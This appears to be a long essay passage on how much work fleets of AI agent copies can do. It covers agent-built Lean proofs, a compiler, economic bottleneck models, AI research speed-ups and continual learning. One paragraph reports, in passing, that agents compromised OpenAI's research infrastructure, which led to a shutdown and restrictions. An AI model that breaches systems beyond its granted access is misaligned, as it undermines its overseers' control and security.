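The startup Axiom Math took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean.

People did more here than in the Fermat project. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and publish the blueprint that the agents received at the start. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), the system worked through 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

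The blueprint was sometimes wrong because the mathematics behind it was wrong. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record. The most serious involved a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which relied on a false claim. Repairing it required a new theorem, which Axiom worked out with two of the experts on the classification. So the project involved more than transcription, although the agents had specialists to turn to when the plan failed.

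These results permit a rough estimate of q for formal proof. One part of the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, took 15 people six years to formalize by hand, as 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, notes. That is 90 person-years if they worked on it full-time, or 18 if they gave it a fifth of their time. Fifty agents running for 24 days amount to 3.3 agent-years, and 31 people could have contributed at most about two person-years in that period. Even on the lower figure, and ignoring the rest of the classification, each copy did the work of about five people:

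(18 − 2) ÷ 3.3 ≈ 4.8

The comparison is crude because the earlier team had to develop methods that later projects could borrow, and Axiom's staff may have prepared for months. But q is clearly well above 1 for formal proof, even after accounting for the overhead of organization.

A million copies would not necessarily do it a million times as fast, because some steps depend on others. 韩 describes another attempt at the classification, led by Tsinghua University. Its 30,298 statements formed a network whose longest chain of dependencies had 458 links. If every statement took equally long, unlimited agents could finish at most 30,298 ÷ 458 ≈ 66 times as fast as one agent. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the Tsinghua system 4.2 times as fast. The system made changes that affected the whole project one at a time, and paused for a person whenever something looked doubtful.

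### A compiler for $20,000

Software is messier than proof, but large parts of it can be divided in a similar way. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. The work cost $20,000, or 20 cents a line.

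The agents wrote the compiler, but Carlini built the tests and the system that let them work without him. TeamDay's *Anthropic* quotes him as saying that the check on the agents' work had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". For part of the checking he used GCC, an established compiler, so that the agents could compare their output with a program known to work.

The result lacked a compiler for 16-bit x86 code, one of several limitations that Carlini could not fix, according to a note on the project by sahilds1 (2026). Chris Lattner, who created some of the most widely used compiler software, reviewed the code. In a quotation on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he compared it to "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. That is high praise for $20,000 of computing, but a company would still need experienced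 engineers to turn it into a product. Lattner concluded that AI automates implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important.

### Whether vaguer work divides the same way

All these jobs had a precise goal and a check that agents could run on each part. The agents could also draw on earlier work. The Fermat agents followed a published version of Wiles's argument, Axiom's had a blueprint drawn from the literature, and Carlini's were writing a kind of program that people have written many times. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads the main human effort to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result, though he was impressed by it as formalization.

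The defects are also alike. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, and the Fermat proof was valid but repetitive, hard to read and fragile. A team of agents with a strict check is reliable on what the check covers and much less reliable on anything else. An organization that cares about maintainability has to find a way to test for it or pay people to review the work.

Work without a clear specification is harder to split because the planner has to say what each part should deliver. In a proof, agents can write the specifications themselves. The Fermat agents wrote some 30,000 intermediate statements, and those that did not help to prove the theorem went unused. A planner has no comparable way to find out that it has divided a research program badly. The parts may all look good and still fail to answer the question, and the planner may discover this only when somebody tries to combine them.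 Models had trouble planning experiments in Epoch AI's trial, which is consistent with this explanation.

The boundary can move, however. Agents in the November run organized themselves below the level of the 60 statements, which a planner in the failed early attempts could not do. Developers can also make some vague work checkable, as Carlini did when he brought in GCC. But organizing the copies has not yet provided a way to choose the goal, or to recognize success when no test exists. An organization of copies can avoid relying on many weak skills by splitting the work, but it still needs judgment in at least one place, and a weakness there affects everything the other copies do.

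### Jobs shaped around AI

Some critics of the drop-in worker idea go further than Gwern does in his point about human-shaped holes. They think that asking when AI will fill an existing job measures AI against the way a company currently organizes its work rather than what the company needs done. They expect firms to eventually break up such jobs and rebuild the work around what AI does well.

There are signs of this already. Lattner thinks AI is becoming the default way to rewrite programs and translate them between languages, and Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have helped its engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. There was no vacancy for that work, so a count of jobs replaced would leave it out. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes dividing the work so that people set the strategy and Claude carries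 it out.

If the critics are right, records from today's workplaces understate what copies could do in organizations designed for them. The estimate of 0.2 workers per agent-workday at OpenAI comes from a laboratory designed for human workers, though it is adapting quickly. But redesigning an organization is hard, open-ended work. The Fermat agents needed a purpose-built platform before they could finish their first proof, and most firms have no equivalent of Lean.

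Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a paper from July, model when an organization would give a task to AI instead of an employee. Put simply, it does so when

F ÷ N + a + r < w + h

F is the fixed cost of developing the AI system, and N is the number of times the organization deploys it. The other costs are per task: a for running a system of the required capability, w for a person's pay and skill, r for the risks that come with the AI, and h for the risks that come with the person. AI risks include unreliable work, rule-breaking and damage to the organization's reputation.

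Suppose a person costs $100 per task plus $10 for risk, while AI costs $31, including its share of development, plus $85 for risk. The person is cheaper, at $110 against $116, and keeps the task. If better checks reduce the AI's risk to $75, its total falls to $106 and it gets the task. In the basic model, splitting the task between them never costs less than giving all of it to the cheaper one, so the whole task switches at once. A small improvement in reliability can therefore take a copy from replacing nobody to replacing everyone who does that task.

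The model also predicts flatter hierarchies, but only if an organization can remove a layer of management without raising its costs, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues present their results as conditional statements, not forecasts. They take each task as given, so the model leaves out the redesign that critics of the drop-in worker expect.

It also assumes that a person is available for any task that is too risky to give to AI. Copies working without people would have to accept the risk, find a way around the task or leave it undone.

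## Finding the step that limits output

A task that AI copies do badly may matter little, or it may hold back all the work around it. Economists call the second kind of task a bottleneck, or weak link. If a project has one, the value of additional copies depends on whether more work on other tasks can make up for it.

### Kremer's O-ring model

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, brittle enough to leak. However well the other parts worked, they could not compensate. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model of production after the seals. In this model a product goes through n steps, with one worker at each. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

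Y = n × B × v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

Here B is the output per worker if everybody works perfectly, and each v is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's step.

The arithmetic is the same as for errors over a long job, except that poor work can lower the value of the product without ruining it. If ten workers each preserve 99% of the value, the product keeps about 90% of it. If each preserves 95%, it keeps about 60%. If one worker preserves only half, the product keeps at most half, however well the other nine work.

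Hiring more people doesn't help either, because Kremer assumes that a firm cannot replace one good worker with several mediocre ones. Two negotiators who would each lose half the value of a deal don't save that half by working together. The firm can only add production lines. Three lines at 95% produce about as much value as two at 99%. That may be fine for a shirt factory, but it doesn't help someone launching a single shuttle.

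Good work at one step is also worth more when the other steps go well. Raising one worker from 95% to 99% adds 2.5% of the full value if the other nine are at 95%, and 3.7% if they are at 99%. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, Benzell and Myers (2025) find that once a technology does one task better than any of the workers, differences in their output depend on the tasks they still do themselves.

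Kremer's rule is too strict for work with a good verifier, where making many attempts and keeping the best one can raise quality. The rule is a much better fit for work that depends on strategy or taste.

### When more of one thing can partly replace another

Most work is more forgiving than a shuttle launch. A company with weak marketing still sells something, and a better product can make up for part of the loss. Economists describe such cases with a constant-elasticity function:

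Y = [a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + aₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task done, and a₁ to aₙ are weights. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. The function is the generalized mean from the four-skill example, with (σ − 1)/σ in place of p. As σ approaches zero, the scarcest task sets the output. At 0.5 the function is a harmonic mean, and at 1 it is a geometric mean. If σ is below 1, unlimited work on some tasks still gives only a finite output.

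The Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this idea to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changed. Output would rise by a factor of

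[1 ÷ (1 − s)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

They set σ at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 1%. To represent all cognitive work, they take half of labor income, or a third of the economy. Infinite productivity there would raise GDP by not quite a fifth. (Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes the journal version of Jones's essay, gives 19% for replacing half of all economic inputs. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives 19% for a third and 35% for a half.)

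Such small gains depend on a low σ, and Jones and Tonetti offer two kinds of evidence for it. Economists' estimates of how easily machinery replaces labor mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and these should be upper limits for σ because they include the effect of moving tasks from people to machines. The share of US business income that goes to computers has also fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing cannot replace the things it is used with. But these data come from decades when machines could do little cognitive work, so σ may be different for AI.

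### The tenfold limit

Suppose that a job takes a person ten hours, that AI can take over nine of them, and that nobody can speed up the tenth. If AI does its part a times as fast as a person, output per person rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ a)

If AI speeds up 90% of the work and the other 10% takes as long as before, that 10% limits how much output can rise. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. AI that is ten times as fast raises output 5.3-fold, AI that is 100 times as fast raises it 9.2-fold, and unlimited AI raises it tenfold. Once output has risen 9.2-fold, running a million times as many copies would raise it only another 9%.

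This limit assumes that every job needs the human hour, and that people stop doing the other nine hours of work and spend all their time on that one. The next table shows what unlimited AI on nine-tenths of the work achieves under other assumptions. People do all the work at first and divide their time evenly among the tasks.

| σ | People do no more of the remaining tenth than before | People spend all their time on the remaining tenth |
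|---|---|---|
| 0 (as a limit) | no gain | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |

Tenfold is therefore a firm ceiling only if the mix of work is rigid. If a product can get by with relatively less of the human part, the ceiling is higher, provided that people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bottlenecks are weaker when tasks can replace one another and when people make that move quickly. An accountant can't become an electrician overnight, so the gains may start near the middle column and rise over the years.

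In the long run, growth depends most on whether any tasks still need people. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, an economy that automates at the historical pace of US business is growing at only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all industries automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040. In the model, incomes would then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists take far more seriously than AI researchers do.

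One of their historical results is that if businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened, even with all the later improvements in the machines. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks, whereas running more copies of a model on tasks it can already do is more like adding machines to the tasks of 1950.

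The 87% is less certain than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated each year. With their figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

### When people concentrate on what is left

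In the simplest version of Amdahl's law, a person does the remaining hour of work as before. In the model in *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), people do the remaining tasks better because they have more time for them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay for general readers, explains this model step by step.

A job has n tasks, and their qualities multiply, as in Kremer's model. A worker has h hours and achieves a quality of a for each hour spent on a task. If the worker divides the time evenly, each task has a quality of ah/n. The firm can also rent a machine that does a task at a fixed quality θ. If machines take over k tasks, output is

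θ^k × [ah ÷ (n − k)]^(n−k)

The expression in brackets grows as k rises, because the worker has more hours for each remaining task. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Because of it, output can rise even if the machines do their tasks somewhat worse than the worker did.

Suppose, for example, that a job has ten tasks, and the worker's original quality and the machines' quality are both 1 on each.

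| Tasks automated | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 21 |
| 6 | 39 |
| 8 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 |

If each machine costs twice the job's original output, one machine isn't worth renting, since it costs 2 and adds only 1.6. But six machines cost 12 and add 38, so a firm that would automate nothing when considering one task at a time would automate six tasks at once when considering the whole job. At the same price, if machine quality rises gradually from zero, the firm rents no machines until quality reaches about 0.8, and then rents four together. This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to automate several tasks at once rather than one by one.

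The last tasks in a job are the hardest to automate. Once nine of a job's ten tasks are automated, the worker spends the whole day on the tenth and does it ten times as well as before, so a machine would have to be ten times as good as the worker originally was. But automating that last task also means the firm no longer has to pay the worker. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* concludes that firms will try hardest to automate jobs with few tasks left, and that truck drivers may therefore be at greater risk than management consultants.

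Amodei, who expects a "country of geniuses", has made a similar point about partial automation. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes him as saying in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%.

The model exaggerates the focus effect by letting quality rise in proportion to time, without limit. A negotiator with ten times as long to prepare will seldom get a deal ten times as good. If extra time soon stops helping, most of the 39-fold gain disappears and the human tasks limit output much more tightly. A proper test would need data that researchers mostly lack. Gans lists three kinds: how people divide their time before and after adopting AI, how well they then do the remaining tasks, and whether firms adopt AI in lumps.

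*Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, gives a different reason to expect the gains from automation to come in sudden jumps. Doing one task often makes a person better at related ones, so people may keep doing some tasks that a machine could do. Automating the first few tasks in a related group then achieves little, and most of the gain comes from automating the rest.

### Steps that sit next to each other

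Gans and Goldfarb's tasks have no particular order. Order is central to the model that Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) present in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. Production is a fixed sequence of steps, and a firm can give each one to a person or to AI. Somebody has to check what AI produces, but if AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain. If one check takes t hours and the steps succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the chain takes up

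t ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)

hours of human time on average, because AI repeats the whole chain until the result passes. A longer chain fails more often, but one check can replace several checks or hours of manual work.

They give an example with three steps, shown here with times in hours.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to check one AI attempt | AI's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
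| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, for a total of 35.4 hours. But if AI does all three, a person has to check only the result of step 3, which takes 4 hours per attempt. The chain succeeds 26% of the time, so it needs about four attempts and 15.6 hours of checking. The best plan therefore gives AI a step that it fails 70% of the time, even though a person is better at it. A weak skill doesn't have to become a bottleneck if AI is strong at the steps before and after it and the final result is easy to check.

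The order of steps can also determine whether AI is useful. For example, a job might have two copies of the hard step from the table and two easier steps that AI does fairly well, with a 70% success rate on each. Each easier step takes a person 8 hours to do by hand or 6 hours to check. If easy and hard steps alternate, the fastest plan is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 hours. If the easy steps are next to each other, AI can do both as a chain, and the total falls to 24.2 hours. An average of AI's skills would not show this difference, because its skill at each step is the same in both cases.

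Progress in this model is uneven too. In a two-step example, a general improvement in AI quality from 0.5 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 means it never fails, reduces human time from 14 hours to about 10.3. The remaining improvement to 1 reduces it to 4 hours, because AI is then reliable enough to chain both steps.

Demirer and colleagues tested the theory against data on which tasks people use Claude for, combined with ratings of which tasks AI could help with. They took the order of tasks from a business organization's descriptions of common processes and, for a wider range of occupations, from a language model. Tasks done with AI formed unbroken runs far more often than they would by chance. Similar tasks were more likely to be done with AI in workflows where the neighboring tasks were too. Among workflows with the same share of tasks AI could help with, people used AI for fewer steps when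 those tasks were scattered.

These results fit the theory, but they show where people use AI, not how much time it saves them. Neighboring tasks may also be alike in ways the ratings don't capture, though comparing similar tasks across workflows partly addresses this. The language model's orderings largely matched documented processes and computer logs of real work.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the final check never makes a mistake and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. The fallible verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct work and 10% of wrong work. With that verifier, 99% of accepted results would be right if AI did only step 3, but only 76% for the three-step chain, so long chains need better checks.

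In the model, AI's own work is free, so the firm already has as many copies as it could want. Even so, output per person in the three-step example rises only 2.5-fold, from one product every 39 hours to one every 15.6. The remaining time goes into checking, which more copies do not speed up.

### Bottlenecks in AI research

AI research is a good test of whether bottlenecks limit output in practice, because it requires both skilled labor and computing power for experiments, and AI has so far added mainly to the labor. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, a post of November 12, describes a loop in which better models supply more research labor, the labor adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. A shortage of computing power would interrupt the loop at the second stage, when researchers have more ideas than they can test.

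METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is evidence about that stage. AI has accelerated research labor, but growth in computing power has not sped up. If computing power were a strong bottleneck, the pace of progress should barely have changed. Davidson concludes that the twofold speed-up rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse.

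Jones and Tonetti's formula shows roughly which values of σ a twofold speed-up would rule out. If labor and computing power each make up half the cost of research, and the pace of progress is proportional to research effort, then with a σ of 0.3 even unlimited labor could speed up progress only 1.35-fold. A twofold speed-up requires a σ above 0.5 or a labor share above about 80%. The 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy therefore looks too low for AI research. But METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3, which a σ of 0.3 allows. Davidson also thinks that some of the recent acceleration came from research becoming easier, for instance through advances in reinforcement learning, rather than from extra labor.

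Davidson says two limits may still apply. Computing power may become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the argument. Many algorithmic improvements may also appear only when developers train larger models, in which case more labor would not bring them sooner without more hardware. METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks counts somewhat against this. Davidson says he has moderately changed his mind about a self-accelerating loop, and he expects automated research to be two to three times as fast even if the loop does not accelerate.

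AI researchers have also pointed to computing power as a limit. Most of those interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said abundant cognitive labor would not speed things up enormously because there was already a backlog of experiments.

OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It says a failure at any step of the research process can constrain the whole loop, and thinks computing power may matter more as other constraints ease. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. But its computing power had also grown, so this doesn't show how much agents could have achieved without the extra hardware.

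A security incident that summer showed how far the effects of a bottleneck can spread. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. In August, OpenAI further restricted work on its Astra models, and the computing power for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. Use of computing power for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. An organization with many projects can likewise keep its AI copies busy by moving them to other work when one project stalls, though that work may be worth less.

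### What an extra copy is worth

As in the earlier four-hour job, one person can keep only a limited number of copies busy. In the ten-hour job, that limit is nine copies working at human speed. Each of the nine is worth one worker, and a tenth copy adds nothing. If plenty of copies are idle, adding a second person increases output by as much as adding ten people used to.

This is a problem for the formula W = N × q, which counts every copy equally. Once one step limits output, q depends on N. Another copy then adds nothing if the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, and an amount that shrinks toward zero if the proportions can vary. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed amount of human work on a tenth of the tasks, ten times as much AI work on the rest brings output to within 2% of the maximum that any number of copies could achieve. Multiplying 300 million copies by the value of the first one can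 therefore greatly overstate their output.

Extra copies are still valuable if they can relieve the constraint. They might prepare a decision so that a person needs ten minutes for it instead of an hour, design experiments that use less computing power, or reorganize the work so that nobody has to do the step. Clever copies can probably get a good deal more out of scarce hardware. But a million copies may achieve no more than a thousand if the scarce input is judgment and they all share the same poor judgment.

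Weak links protect much less against damage. Jones warns that they may speed up the risks from AI even as they slow the benefits, because breaking a single link can do great harm. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Copies that lack one skill needed to run a bank might still be able to shut it down.

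## Allowing for the lack of learning on the job

New employees often cost a firm more than they contribute. They interrupt colleagues with questions and do work that somebody has to redo. Six months later they know which customers pay late, why a spreadsheet has an odd extra column and what their manager will object to. They picked up most of this while working, without being taught, and remembered it.

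A copy may also get noticeably better over a few hours, but because its weights are fixed, it loses the improvement when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* attributes this to the lack of any path from a model's context window to its weights. Researchers call the ability to keep such improvements continual learning.

### Patel's argument

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case that the lack of learning on the job limits the value of AI workers more than raw ability does. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at these short, language-only tasks. A human editor at that level would improve with feedback, but Patel could only keep rewriting the prompt.

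Patel compared working with models that can't learn on the job to teaching the saxophone to a line of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong for the next one, who has never touched the instrument either. Nobody will learn to play that way, however good the notes become. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, because models could do many subtasks but could not build up the context that an employee needs. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor with six months on the job would understand his preferences and audience as well as a person would.

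Two replies below the essay accept that learning matters but expect the problem to be easier to solve. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he considers these differences of degree. He also thought that other obstacles limited AI on most useful tasks, since agents in mid-2025 could not match a person given three hours to write software. Agents have since improved greatly at such tasks, so lack of experience probably accounts for more of the remaining gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, gave a 50% chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up the research.

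Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Amodei was more optimistic.

Patel has since changed his mind about how long the problem will last. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. He found it "super implausible" that a million automated researchers that lacked a child's learning abilities could discover how to learn efficiently. By November 2026 he expected automated AI research to produce superintelligence by 2030, possibly as early as 2027. His reason, given in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), is that AI research resembles the well-specified mathematics that models now excel at.

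Patel has not withdrawn the claim about today's systems, though. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, but still can't be his video editor.

### Ways around fixed weights

The simplest substitute for learning on the job is to keep the whole record of the job in the context window. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, considers whether six months of work might eventually fit. If a person reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, six months comes to about 7 million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test of retrieving passages from texts of half a million to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For written work, six months is therefore only about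 seven times the length of the longest texts in that test.

However, an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, so a video editor would fill such a window in an hour. Long contexts also use a lot of memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, each token takes up 320 kilobytes, so 7 million tokens would need more than 2 terabytes for each copy. Newer designs use less memory. It is also harder to draw the right lesson from a long record than to find a passage in it.

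Agents can also carry written notes from one session to the next. When a long session fills the context window, many agents summarize it and continue from the summary (compaction). Patel complained in 2025 that Anthropic's coding agent would often undo a hard-won improvement after compaction because the summary had left out the reason for it. OpenAI has addressed this in Codex, which with GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows without repeatedly compressing them, and can search earlier windows for a test result or requirement that the notes omitted. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job, without a theoretical breakthrough. That is plausible for knowledge people can write down, but less so for skills like playing the saxophone.

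Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a firm's own examples. Greenblatt thought that this, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's podcast problems. But training on new material can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and each update needs new safety tests. Fine-tuning is also too cumbersome for small tasks. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answered that the model would have to learn how her laboratory prepares slides, and that her job includes many other small tasks, each needing its own training.

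Separate weights also take more computing power to run, because computers run a model efficiently when thousands of sessions share one set of weights. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that running personal weights for one individual might take over 100 times as much computing power per session. At that rate, hardware for 300 million identical copies would run at most 3 million individually trained ones.

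A newer method, on-policy self-distillation, tries to move what a model learned in a session into its weights:

1. The model works through a long session and gets better at the job.
2. The developer keeps this experienced version, with the session still in its context, as a teacher. The same model without that context is the student.
3. The student attempts similar work.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its prediction of each token moves closer to the teacher's.

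The student gets feedback on every token, and nobody has to grade the result. But it can learn only what the teacher learned within the session, including the teacher's mistakes.

Patel also describes a more speculative idea, "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its workplace and practices in it. After two hours each on an unfamiliar Atari game, the game-playing system EfficientZero would probably beat a human novice, because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. Simulating an office is far harder than simulating an Atari game. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually.

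### Measuring improvement with experience

A high score late in a job doesn't prove that an agent has learned anything, since it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same series of tasks, once with its past experience and once starting afresh each time. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

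If experience raises a score from 40 to 55 out of 100, the gain is 15 ÷ 60 = 25%.

The six series included forecasting sales, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase. In another series, the agent answered 40 questions about a database with cryptic table names, and scored higher if it used fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed formats, so some of what the agent had learned was no longer correct.

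The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its history left in the context window, gained 25.4% on average. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4's gain fell from 20.1% to 7.8% with a notepad, and to 8.6% with a more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons at over three times the cost. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, so a more capable model was not clearly a better learner.

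Results also varied widely by task. Anthropic's coding agent gained 65% in sales forecasting, while the best system overall learned almost nothing about poker, the codebase or a series of disease studies. Agents often kept an early belief after feedback had shown it was wrong. The models tested are no longer the newest, but the test was much shorter than a real job, with only tens of tasks in each series.

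*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested written notes as a form of memory for AI agents in a simulated bank. The agents handled each of 97 customer requests four times and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, an agent with memory wrote a rule for similar situations. In one version the agent was told only whether it had succeeded, while in another it also saw the correct actions after every failure.

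| Condition | Mistral Large | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Memory, told only success or failure | 10.3% | not tested |
| Memory, shown the correct actions | 17.0% | 39.7% |
| Other model's finished notes | 28.9% | 31.4% |

These are averages over the four attempts. With corrections, Sonnet 5 improved from 26 successes on the first attempt to 48 on the fourth. That is a large gain for a model with fixed weights, but on the fourth attempt the model still failed about half the requests, even though it had seen the right answer after each earlier failure.

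The test also favored memory. The feedback was always accurate, the same requests kept coming back, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Every agent tried all 97 requests once before repeating any, so most first attempts could draw on lessons from earlier customers. Yet agents with memory did not do clearly better on first attempts than agents without it. The notes helped in familiar situations but apparently not in new ones. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to how little the requests had in common. A bank employee would probably have learned something general from the first 90 customers.

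Notes can also make an agent worse. Tablan and colleagues cite work by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts in an agent's memory and silently dropped some of the rules it was meant to follow. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how a shared memory can carry a rule from one kind of programming repair into the instructions for unrelated ones. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) reports that when a model kept consolidating its notes, they helped at first but later made it do worse than having no memory. The damage depended on how much the model had written, not on any single bad note.

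*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (October 2026) concludes that agents still cannot reliably improve over long deployments. It adds that many tests mainly measure whether an agent can recall its history, not whether that history helps it act better.

### Newcomers and experienced staff

The best models now learn very well compared with people who are also new to a task. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an agent learns to solve unfamiliar environments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The foundation that runs the test found that Astra used actions more efficiently than its human baseline on 96% of levels. In November, Patel still listed the speed at which people master new video games as a key difference from AI. This result suggests that the difference has disappeared in small environments, where everything worth learning can be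 learned in one session.

An employer usually compares an agent with someone who already knows the job. The 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's contractors and its own engineers roughly indicates how much that knowledge matters. Some of the gap may reflect differences in skill, but a copy that only matched the contractors would be a poor substitute for the engineers.

### If every copy could learn from one

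People can pass on only part of what they know, and each new colleague has to learn it again. But if a developer could get one AI copy's experience into the weights, every other copy could have it immediately. A million copies working for one day would collect about 4,000 working years of experience. Patel himself argued in 2025 that an AI that learned every job at once might become superintelligent without any further improvement in its algorithms.

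The bank experiment gives modest support. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Sonnet 5's notes, which beats even the 24% it reached on its last attempt with its own. Sonnet 5, the stronger model, also gained from Mistral Large's notes. Any number of copies can use the same set of notes, just as the agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used a shared record.

But experience probably has diminishing returns. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work, and doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. He suspects learning follows a power law in the number of copies. If the exponent were 0.3, a million copies would learn about 63 times as much as one. Much of what each copy learned would also be useful only to the firm it worked for, although that matters less if all the copies work for the same organization.

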